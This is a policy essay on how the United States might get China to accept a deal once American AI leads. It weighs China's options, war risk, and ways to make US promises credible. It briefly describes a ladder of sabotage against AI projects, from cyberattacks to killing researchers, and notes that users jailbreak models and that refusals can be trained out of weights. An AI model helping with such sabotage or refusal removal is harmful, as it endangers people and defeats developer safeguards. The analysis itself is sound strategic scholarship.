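China was enlarging its nuclear arsenal before anyone offered it a deal on AI. The Pentagon estimated in its December 2025 report to Congress that China had a little over 600 warheads through 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030.

Extra warheads would help China little against a very capable attacker if they were all in places the attacker could find. If American AI could locate and destroy 99 of every 100 warheads, an arsenal of 600 would leave China with six, and an arsenal of 1,000 would leave it with ten. Hiding warheads in different ways would help more, because a single breakthrough would be less likely to expose them all. In his essay in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon lists several ways to do this. China could put bombs into orbit and bring them down on unpredictable paths, or copy Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile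 defenses could not stop. It could also put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, a large inland lake where American submarine hunters could not follow them.

Fearon also explains why a weak economy would not leave China helpless. North Korea has a tiny fraction of American wealth and firepower, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to coerce it into disarming. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares then becomes at least as important as its conventional strength, and Fearon names Taiwan as one of the issues over which states might bid high.

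I am not sure this settles the matter, though many Chinese writers would say it does because China obviously cares more about Taiwan than Americans do. An American president could believe that China would use nuclear weapons to save the Party and still doubt that it would use them to win an island it has lived without since 1949. China's promise since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first also makes a nuclear threat over Taiwan harder to issue. More warheads would protect the mainland and reduce the need for an American promise about the Party's survival. They would do much less to help Beijing gain Taiwan, although they would make an American president think hard before fighting for it.

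### Sabotage

Delaney describes a ladder of actions China could take against American AI. The lowest rung is cyberattacks on data centres and training runs. The next includes untraceable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables or damage power connections, and the murder of leading researchers. Missile strikes on data centres would be far more dangerous, and the top rung is nuclear explosions, including one high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across much of the United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the top.

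The lower steps are plausible because China has already prepared for something like them. American agencies reported in February 2024 that a Chinese hacking group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and communications companies, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so the same access could be used against AI.

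Sabotage usually causes only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Beijing would have to keep finding new ways in while American companies moved their work to better-protected sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure so resilient that such attacks hardly seem worth attempting.

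China would also have to decide when to attack. Delaney notes that there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, because the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time. An early attack would look like unprovoked aggression over a commercial product, but if China waited too long, American AI would already be defending American networks.

Still, sabotage could help Beijing bargain. An unexplained failure at an important data centre could remind Washington that China had not yet lost, and Washington might then offer better terms.

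### Would taking Taiwan stop American AI?

Seizing the island is the only alternative that could give Beijing what it says it wants, and it is also the riskiest. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times. The United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion in most runs, with heavy losses on every side. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by almost 17 percent and America's by about 7 percent in the first year. China has improved its forces since then, but the dominant United States assumed here would have improved its own faster.

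A blockade would be easier than an invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so Chinese ships could slow the chip plants without landing troops. Beijing could also lift a blockade at any time, which makes it a better tool for bargaining.

Either would cut the supply of new chips to American AI companies but would not remove the chips already in American data centres or the models already trained on them. Suppose American companies have 80 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 20, and in peace both would double within a year, to 160 and 40. If a blockade cut off Taiwan, and plants elsewhere added only 10 units for the Americans and five for the Chinese, they would reach 90 and 25. The Americans would have lost far more in absolute terms, but they would still have 3.6 times as much computing power as the Chinese, compared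 with four times before.

The ratio could narrow faster if China's own chip plants survived and kept expanding while American companies waited for new ones. China has been building a domestic supply chain for years, whereas the United States has relied on Taiwan. But Chinese plants still depend on foreign machines and materials that would probably stop arriving, and American missiles could reach the plants.

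Beijing also could not count on capturing a working chip industry. TSMC's factories need constant supplies and maintenance from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced machines, could disable those machines remotely. Engineers might also leave or refuse to cooperate.

So a war over Taiwan would delay the American lead more than stop it. How much that would help Beijing depends on when the delay comes. If AI progress still required huge numbers of new chips, losing a year or two could keep the United States from ever becoming dominant. But the chips already installed might be enough for American dominance if AI systems were already improving themselves through better software. War would also remove most of the remaining political objections in Washington to using AI against China as quickly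 as possible.

AI could give Beijing a different reason to act. Fearon thinks better targeting might help whichever side used it first, and one of his examples is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A good model would be enough for that, even if it weren't the world's best, as long as China's army had learned to use it sooner.

### Would fear of AI start a war?

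*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power will fear for its survival if a rival seems about to build superintelligence alone, and will therefore sabotage the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists between AI powers because data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. On this view, Beijing has a strong alternative to any deal, and the United States would never get to make an offer from a position of victory, because China would have sabotaged the American project first.

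Delaney divides the argument into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that, if so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. The first two together come to 42 percent and all three to about 25 percent, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is likely. These estimates are one researcher's guesses.

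Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms. According to a later version of their study, quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), the danger depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and permanently. Each condition can fail on its own. Leaders may not believe the forecasts, the new technology may spread slowly through an economy and an army, or an attack on a nuclear power may be too dangerous.

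Fearon disputes an earlier step in the argument. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, and if it does, reaching AGI first would bring no sudden leap in military power that would justify panic. He also doubts that a leader would deliberately launch a first strike just because it had become more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis already under way, in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

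Governments act on what they believe, which weakens this reassurance. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence fails if a government considers the loss of its sovereignty worse than war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But they note that Kennedy accepted a real risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

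Some of this disagreement is about words. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly have sabotage in mind, so a cyberattack that ruined a training run would count as a success for their theory. Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war, and the same cyberattack might never lead to one. Expecting Chinese sabotage is consistent with expecting American restraint. The substantive dispute is over what happens when sabotage fails. Hendrycks and his coauthors think China could keep escalating, while Fearon's argument implies that it would have no need to, because its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

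On the available evidence, open war to stop American AI looks unlikely, mainly because Beijing would have to be convinced of too many things at once. Covert sabotage looks much more likely, especially since Chinese hackers have already been found inside American infrastructure. The estimated likelihood of war should rise sharply if American AI begins to produce new weapons every few months and Chinese leaders can see it happening.

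### Why a poor deal might still win

None of these alternatives is very attractive once the United States is well ahead. If China waits, it may fall further behind. Theft would still leave it short of chips, the effects of sabotage are temporary, and China could lose both its army and Taiwan if it invaded. More warheads would make the mainland safer but would not unify it with Taiwan. Beijing might therefore accept a US offer even if it disliked the terms and distrusted Washington.

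In 1944, Finland accepted terms from a government it had strong reasons to distrust. The Soviet Union had broken a non-aggression pact with Finland five years earlier. The armistice required the Finns to give up about a tenth of their territory, pay heavy reparations and accept a Soviet naval base near Helsinki, but continuing the war would have been worse. Finland kept its independence and its elections, and Moscow gave up the base in 1956. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops in under treaties of mutual assistance in 1939, and Stalin annexed all three the next year. Unlike them, Finland had shown that conquering it would mean heavy losses, and China could show the same far more convincingly.

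Beijing may also accept a doubtful promise if it is unsure that the United States will become dominant. Suppose a deal is worth 30 to Beijing if Washington keeps it and nothing if Washington breaks it, while attacking now is worth 20. If Beijing is certain of American dominance, it must be at least 67 percent confident that a dominant United States would keep its word. If it sees only an even chance of dominance, it needs just 33 percent confidence, because without American dominance China could still punish cheating and the promise would hold.

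But the same uncertainty also makes waiting more attractive. Suppose waiting is worth 35 if the United States does not become dominant and 10 if it does. If Beijing were certain of American dominance, it would still rather attack than wait, so it would need 67 percent confidence to sign, as before. With an even chance of dominance, waiting is worth 22.5, which is better than attacking, so Beijing needs 50 percent confidence instead of 33. Doubt about American AI still makes the deal easier to accept, but by less than it first seemed. But if Beijing put the chance of American dominance below one in five, waiting would be worth more than 30, and Beijing would reject even a promise it fully trusted.

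Washington could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for less, such as a promise not to use force against Taiwan for 20 years. Beijing could still train new models, hide its missiles and hope that the balance changed, so it would give up only the use of force, which already looked like its worst alternative. Aschenbrenner's deal also asks China to accept limits on its AI. That would take away waiting and copying, which are probably the alternatives Beijing values most, so an American promise would have to be far more believable for Beijing to accept it in exchange.

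## What could make an American promise believable?

Washington could arrange to lose something valuable if it broke its word, or it could make the promise physically hard to break. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, examine both approaches in their February 2026 paper on how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, even if it could. That promise is narrower than the one Beijing would want about Taiwan, which they do not discuss.

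They see two obstacles to making such a promise believable. One is that the United States may become so rich and strong that a penalty that looks severe today would hardly hurt it. A deposit of $600 billion is about 2 percent of annual American output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.2 percent, and Washington might not mind losing it.

The other obstacle is that American intentions could change, either under a new president or once the United States became dominant. No American official has ever held the power that dominance would bring, so their past behavior could tell Beijing little about how they would use it.

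### When would a promise bind?

In Patell and Guest's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only Washington knows which. It makes a promise and sets a penalty, m, for breaking it. China then decides whether to attack at once. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A restrained United States gains nothing by doing so, while an aggressive one gains V.

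An aggressive United States will therefore keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as V, the value of exploiting China. If V is 50 and the penalty is 30, the United States gains 20 by breaking its promise. If the penalty is 60, it would lose 10, so it keeps the promise. In the model, the penalty is certain. If there were only an even chance that anyone would impose it, the penalty would have to be at least 100 to deter the same gain of 50.

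Beijing could learn almost nothing from Washington's willingness to sign, because an aggressive government also wants to avoid a Chinese attack and would sign too. In the model, an aggressive government refuses only if the penalty is large enough and it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects China to build the same technology later.

Spending money up front does not help either. Suppose Washington gives China a large gift to show good faith, and a war would leave the United States worse off by 8. A restrained government would give up to 8 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would give up to 58, because peace would also let it gain 50 later. The gift therefore can't show Beijing which government it faces, since the aggressive one would be willing to give anything the restrained one would. Nor would the gift change what Washington wants to do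 later, because the money is gone whether or not Washington keeps its word. The same is true of yearly payments that continue whatever happens. Race advocates who hope that sharing AI's benefits would reassure Beijing should therefore expect less from it. China might welcome the benefits, but they would not prove good intentions.

### How sure would Beijing have to be?

Patell and Guest also consider a restrained government that may later turn aggressive. In this case, China waits if the harm from being exploited later, multiplied by its probability, is no greater than the harm from a war now.

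The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose war would do China 8 units of harm and being exploited would do it 20. China waits if it puts the chance of an aggressive United States below 0.4 (8 divided by 20). At 0.3, the expected harm from waiting is 6, which is less than the harm from war, and at 0.5 it is 10, which is more. Now suppose Beijing also sees only an even chance that the United States gains the advantage at all. The expected harm from waiting falls by half, so China waits as long as it puts the chance of an aggressive United States below 0.8.

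Doubt about whether an attack would work has a similar effect. If the United States were otherwise certain to gain the advantage, and an attack had an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would again be 0.8. With both doubts, Beijing would wait even if it were certain that the United States was aggressive.

A flawed promise could therefore still prevent a war. In the first version of the example, a promise would be enough if it lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of being exploited from 0.5 to 0.35. The same reduction would not be enough for a deal that also limited China's AI.

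A promise about Taiwan might need a smaller penalty than a promise about China's survival, because Washington would gain less from recognising the island than from eliminating its main rival. But a breach would be harder to prove, because the two governments disagree about what counts as a change in Taiwan's status.

### Public pledges

The simplest device is a public pledge, because a president who breaks one risks losing trust at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think a president would still have some reason to keep the pledge, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling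 a resentful one, but that this probably wouldn't be enough by itself to restrain an aggressive government.

Washington already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the 1972 communiqué with China, so another pledge would add little unless something else changed. Regular talks might help, because Beijing could watch for signs that American aims were shifting. Appointing officials with a record of restraint might also help, though a later president could replace them.

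Americans also disagree in public about what to promise. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy describes "a decent peace" with China as possible, on terms that favour Americans but that China could accept. In a July paper, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, called that claim "quite without substance" and attacked the administration for underrating China's aims (NIPP 2026). Chinese officials can read both documents and have to guess which view will prevail in ten years.

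In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and would use them as a base for further steps.

### Could Congress hold a president back?

Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over any decision to launch a surprise attack. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it.

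The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026 without authorisation from Congress, tested these rules. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) recounts that when the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to the speaker of the House that the hostilities "have terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since April 7. The US Navy was still blockading Iran. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarises a session for congressional staff at which two former government lawyers, Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane, rejected his argument. Finucane pointed out that the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war during the American Civil War.

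On June 23 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to end the hostilities with Iran, as the House had already done. By then Washington had lifted the blockade and was negotiating with Tehran. Supporters called the resolution binding, but the administration considers such measures unconstitutional. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump* (2026) notes that in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against congressional measures that do not go to the president for signature. Nearly four months after the war started, Congress had opposed it but had not shown that it could make a president stop.

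A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack using advanced AI might be over in an afternoon, and if autonomous drones carried it out, it might not involve any service members, so the requirement might not apply. A president can also order a covert operation and tell only eight congressional leaders, or in some cases explain it to Congress afterwards.

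Congress could strengthen the law by shortening the 60-day limit and defining "hostilities", as Bridgeman suggested. It could also refuse to pay for an operation, as it did with the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. But a law that applies only after an attack has begun will not protect a country if the attack has already disarmed it.

War-powers rules would help Beijing even less on Taiwan, because a president can recognise the island or send it missiles without any fighting. They could also harm Taiwan, since a rule that delays an American attack on China might also delay American help against an invasion. Congress would probably make an exception for defending the island, and a president could then start a war with China by claiming to defend Taiwan. Patell and Guest note that Washington partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping to defend another country, and that a future government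 could justify destroying a rival in the same way.

### AI that would refuse the order

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that American AI would be less likely to help destroy a foreign state. If officials could remove the rule only through a public procedure, Beijing would get some warning. A stronger version would guarantee that every American system always refused to help.

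Nobody knows how to provide that guarantee. Users still find ways to make AI models do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train a refusal out of it. Beijing would have to check every powerful system it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. A model could also comply with the rule and still do damage. It might design a better underwater sensor for whale research, and the navy could use that sensor to find Chinese submarines. It might also help build a newer model without the rule.

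The American government may not want AI that can refuse it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over much smaller limits. Anthropic ruled out using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked one of its two designations in August, but the following month a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A government that treats two restrictions from a supplier as a security risk would probably object strongly to an AI that could veto a war.

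The rule would need to define Taiwan's status, a question the two governments have avoided since 1972. If the specification treated Taiwan as part of China, American AI might refuse to help defend the island. If it listed Taiwan as a sovereign state, Beijing could call the document a breach of a status-quo guarantee. If it left Taiwan's status undefined, whoever trained the model would be deciding American policy on Taiwan, perhaps without realizing it.

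### Chips held abroad

Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. The penalty would not depend on anyone's anger, but the deposit would still have to be worth at least V. The timing of its return also matters, because if Washington recovered the deposit after ten years, an aggressive American government could wait until then to attack.

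Patell and Guest's best answer is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control. The host country would seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Until then, Americans would use them over the internet, so Washington might agree to leave them there indefinitely.

The host would have to act fast, because a dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force. But Washington would then have to attack its rival and the host at the same time, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone. The United States would also have to add to the deposit regularly, because chips age quickly and the American economy might be growing fast. Patell and Guest briefly suggest depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts, but a government prepared to destroy a nuclear power would probably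 accept losing even the original Declaration of Independence.

Escrow might work better for a promise not to recognize Taiwan formally. Recognition is a public act with a date, so the country hosting the escrow would know when to act, and Washington would gain much less from it than from crushing China. But if Washington trained a few more Taiwanese soldiers every year, the host would have no clear point at which to act. The host would also have to be willing to anger the United States and free of Beijing's influence, and few countries are both. Taiwan would want Beijing to make a similar deposit and lose it if China blockaded the island.

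### Penalties that nobody has to vote for

Patell and Guest also describe automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. China would have a reason to fake evidence of a strike, and Washington a reason to build data centres without the switch.

They see a partial precedent in the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed it, any country in the deal could report a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). Because the vote was on continuing relief, a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them.

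Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism against Iran in August 2025. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted on September 19 to keep the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned about a week later. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes a mechanism that "cannot be blocked".

Russia and China have blocked much of its effect anyway. They argue that the sanctions never returned, because the three European countries skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had not kept their side of the deal. Mohammadhossein Sedehi (2026) explains in *UN Sanctions on Iran* that the committee overseeing the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from adding a company to the list, investigating a violation or even agreeing on an agenda. In June 2026 the Council had to hold a vote, which passed 11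 to 2, just to meet on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

The sanctions returned on schedule, but governments still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused. An automatic penalty against the United States would be even harder to enforce. Washington could dispute the trigger, as Moscow and Beijing did, and few countries would want to sanction the world's dominant economy.

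A deal on Taiwan could include a simpler automatic penalty. If the United States recognised Taiwan, China's promise not to use force would lapse. This would need no host country, committee or switch. But the penalty's value would depend on how much Washington still feared Chinese force, and a dominant United States might fear it very little.

### Weapons that can only defend

The design of some weapons might reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987 as weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Such a weapon would have to detect the attack on its own. Its owner might trigger a false detection in order to strike first, or an enemy might hide a real attack from it.

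A limit on where a weapon works is easier to build, since the weapon only has to detect its own position. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering Chinese airspace. Beijing would still need to inspect a large part of the American arsenal, make sure nobody could remove the limit, and look for missiles that never had it.

Taiwan already has sea mines and short-range anti-ship missiles, which can help stop an invasion fleet but cannot threaten the government in Beijing. If Washington relied on such weapons to defend the island, China would have less reason to fear for its own survival. American commanders might object because they would want the option of hitting the ports and airfields used to launch the invasion.

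Even so, a perfect shield around Taiwan would remove Beijing's main deterrent to a declaration of independence, so better defences would need to come with a firmer promise about the island's status.

### What a treaty would add

A treaty could combine some of these devices with terms on Taiwan. The United States might promise not to recognise the island or base forces there, and China might promise not to attack or blockade it. Compliance with some of these promises would be easy to check.

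| Promise | Who could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The US does not recognise Taiwan | Anyone, within hours | Private encouragement to Taipei |
| No American bases on Taiwan | China, by satellite | Small teams dressed as contractors |
| Fewer arms sales | China, from notices to Congress | Software, parts and technical advice |
| Fewer Chinese ships and aircraft near Taiwan | Taiwan's military, which publishes daily counts | Submarines |
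| Fewer Chinese landing ships | The US and private satellite companies | Civilian ferries that the army could borrow |
| A limited American missile shield | China, by counting radars and interceptors | How well the interceptors work |
| No American AI tracking China's missiles and submarines | Nobody, at present | Nearly everything |

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might even let countries make binding commitments. But a dominant United States would probably have built the best monitoring systems, and China would have to trust them or use worse ones.

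Even if Beijing could check that the United States was keeping a treaty, that would not make the United States stay in it. In 1954 Washington signed a defence treaty with the government in Taipei. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending it, without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Beijing welcomed the outcome, but it showed how easily a later president could leave a treaty that favoured Beijing.

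Congress probably could not make an American promise believable by passing a law against recognising Taiwan, even if Democrats and Republicans both wanted one, because recognition is the president's decision alone.

The most useful clause in a treaty might be one requiring notice before either side left. If Washington had to announce its withdrawal a year before recognising Taiwan, Beijing would have time to negotiate, find support abroad or prepare its forces. A president could ignore the clause, but that would be a much more obvious breach than a disputed one involving trainers or radar stations. The clause would become less useful to China as the United States became more dominant, because China would have fewer ways to use the year.

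Making some promises too believable is also dangerous. Patell and Guest worry that if Washington could bind itself, rivals could press it to accept unreasonable demands. They consider respect for a rival's sovereignty a reasonable demand, but Beijing could describe a promise never to defend Taiwan as respect for China's sovereignty. If China's army were sure that the United States could not break that promise, an invasion would look much safer.

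### Trading a little at a time

Instead of making one large promise, Washington could limit arms sales to Taiwan step by step, each in return for a change in Chinese deployments. If either side cheated, the other would lose only what it had conceded in that step.

Suppose that each side can make a concession that costs it 6 and is worth 10 to the other. If they exchange everything at once, a side that delivers while the other cheats loses 6. If they exchange a tenth at a time, each round costs a side 0.6 and brings it 1, so both gain 0.4. A side that cheats saves 0.6 once and loses all the later gains. Both therefore do better by continuing, provided that they expect each round to have at least a 60 percent chance of leading to another. (These numbers are an illustration too.)

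The exchange should not have an announced last round. If both sides knew that the tenth round was the last, neither would have a reason to deliver in it. Expecting the other to cheat then, neither would have a reason to deliver in the ninth, and so on back to the start. Commitments that each side must keep renewing, such as yearly ceilings on new arms sales and limits on patrols, are safer to trade than a list of concessions leading to a final settlement.

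As a small first step, China could keep its military aircraft on its side of the strait's centre line for six months while Washington held back one arms sale that it had named in advance. Taiwan's radars would show whether China had complied, and if its aircraft crossed the line again, Washington could immediately notify Congress of the sale. Unlike with the 2026 hold on arms sales, it would be clear what the United States was getting in return.

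Later steps could cover Chinese landing ships and American arms orders not yet in production, because both take years to replace. Washington should leave Taiwan's mines, short-range anti-ship missiles and air defences until last, or leave them out altogether. These weapons do the most to stop an invasion, and a mistake about Chinese intentions would be hardest to repair if Taiwan had given them up.

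American dominance could end such an exchange. If the United States could defeat an invasion easily, fewer Chinese patrols would be worth less to it. If a Chinese step came to be worth only 0.5 to Washington, while Washington still lost 0.6 by taking its own step, it would stop. Washington might also lose less from its own steps, because American forces could make up for the weapons that Taiwan did not buy, so the exchange could survive. But that would depend on both sides still wanting what they were getting, and Beijing could not count on that lasting for decades.

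Taiwan would also need a say, because it would provide most of the radar evidence while having fewer weapons. A U.S. president who agreed on the limits with Beijing would also have to deal with Congress and the Six Assurances. A pause in new orders would be much easier to defend in Washington and Taipei if Taiwan's government had accepted it before it was announced.

### Leaving China able to retaliate

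Washington's most believable assurance might be to leave China able to punish the United States. Mazarr argues that guaranteed retaliation was the true source of nuclear peace during the Cold War, since neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep that balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

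In the model, Chinese retaliation could serve as the penalty m. Suppose exploiting China would be worth 50 to an aggressive United States and retaliation would cost it 1,000. A 5 percent chance of retaliation would then be enough to deter it. This penalty would not require a third country to seize anything, and Americans would not care less about losing their cities as they grew richer. A change in American intentions would also matter less, because a new president would face the same warheads as the last one.

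A secure nuclear deterrent would protect China's survival better than it would protect its claim to Taiwan. If recognising Taiwan were a gain of 5 for Washington and nuclear retaliation a loss of 1,000, a one-in-200 chance of retaliation would be enough to deter recognition. Beijing might struggle to convince Washington that a diplomatic announcement carried even that small a risk. But recognition could lead to a conventional war, and American leaders could not be sure that it would stay conventional. The deterrent would therefore make an American promise about Taiwan more believable, but Beijing would still need the promise.

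China could do much to keep its nuclear deterrent secure by hiding its missiles and submarines well. Washington could help by limiting its missile defences. It accepted such limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union left themselves largely open to each other's missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. In 2025 Trump ordered a much larger missile shield, which he calls the Golden Dome, so American policy is currently moving away from such limits.

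Beijing would also need more than a limit on interceptors. AI that could find every Chinese launcher might run in any large data centre, and the United States could develop it without building anything that would stand out in satellite images. Beijing would probably respond with decoys and the other countermeasures that Fearon lists. Washington could agree not to treat these measures as preparations for an attack, and it would give up little by doing so.

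Race advocates would find a secure Chinese deterrent much harder to accept, because it does not fit Aschenbrenner's plan. If Washington left China's nuclear weapons safe from attack, Beijing could more easily believe American promises, but the United States would no longer have the decisive advantage that was supposed to get China to negotiate.

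## Would an offer made before either side has won do better?

Race advocates would wait to make their offer until China had lost and could do little if the United States broke its word. Washington could instead negotiate while the race was still open and a Chinese refusal would still harm American interests. But an early deal can do better only if it also limits how far ahead the United States gets. If Washington promised in 2027 never to recognise Taiwan and became dominant in 2030, it would then have the same reasons to break the promise as if it had signed in 2030.

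### Bargaining over the lead itself

In the models of Fearon and Powell, the two countries cannot change how power shifts between them. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising country does not give up some of its future power. In his model, two countries divide a territory and also the military resources that will decide who would win a war in the next period. If they can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising country gives up enough resources now that its rival can accept whatever it demands later, so neither has to trust a promise about the future.

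In the earlier example, China attacked if an American AI lead would cut its chance of winning a war below about 43 percent. If Washington accepted limits on its AI that left China with a 45 percent chance of winning, the two governments could find terms that China preferred to war, even if China expected Washington to demand as much as it could afterward.

One of Chadefaux's examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy, but the United States was building a fleet that would soon overtake it. Under the treaty the Americans scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Japan also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on Taiwan, then a Japanese colony called Formosa. The United States accepted the same limit in Guam and the Philippines, which helped persuade Japan to accept a smaller fleet. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended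 in 1936. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft flew from Formosa to bomb the Philippines.

Chadefaux admits that such bargains can fail when power grows in large jumps, as it does when a country gets its first nuclear weapon. A limit may then be too loose to reassure the rival, or so tight that it endangers the country accepting it instead. AI could pose the same problem if one more training run might produce superintelligence.

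Other kinds of power are hard to separate from wealth. A country can scrap a battleship without becoming much poorer, but if it gives up AI, it also gives up medicines and economic growth. Chadefaux shows that in such cases war can return if the rising country cares less about the future than the declining one. Suppose limiting its AI would cost the United States 10 units of wealth this year and save it 15 next year by preventing a war. A government that counted next year's losses at 90 percent of their value would accept the limits, since 13.5 is more than 10. One that counted them at half their value would not. Chadefaux suspects that the most dangerous pair is an impatient rising democracy and a patient declining autocracy, which is the pair race advocates expect, though he warns that nobody can measure patience directly.

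A country that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others, so Washington would have to think about Russia too. Leaders may also be punished at home for such a deal. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, after he signed a second naval treaty that many officers considered treason.

Secrecy is another obstacle. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of work with Alexandre Debs, argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments. It also argues that if rivals can see the decision to invest, peace prevails, because the state considering the investment expects an attack and holds back. American AI companies invest mostly for commercial reasons and keep much of their research secret, so Beijing could easily misread what they are building.

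### What the early proposals would trade

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies continue to train models, but under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same time. The governments also limit economic growth, because if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, and the arms race would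 start again in another form.

The United States would give up most of its lead in return for time to make AI safe, and China would get a tie in a race it was losing. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said that if the deal broke down, each country should lose the computing power it had added since signing. Each could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

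In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose sharing the technology instead of slowing it. They point out that one country can copy an AI model for another at almost no cost, unlike a missile. But neither country could believe a promise to share, because the other could hide its best model and hand over a worse one. They therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and giving the merged lab enough money and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. Each country would get its own version of every model and about half the computing power for running them.

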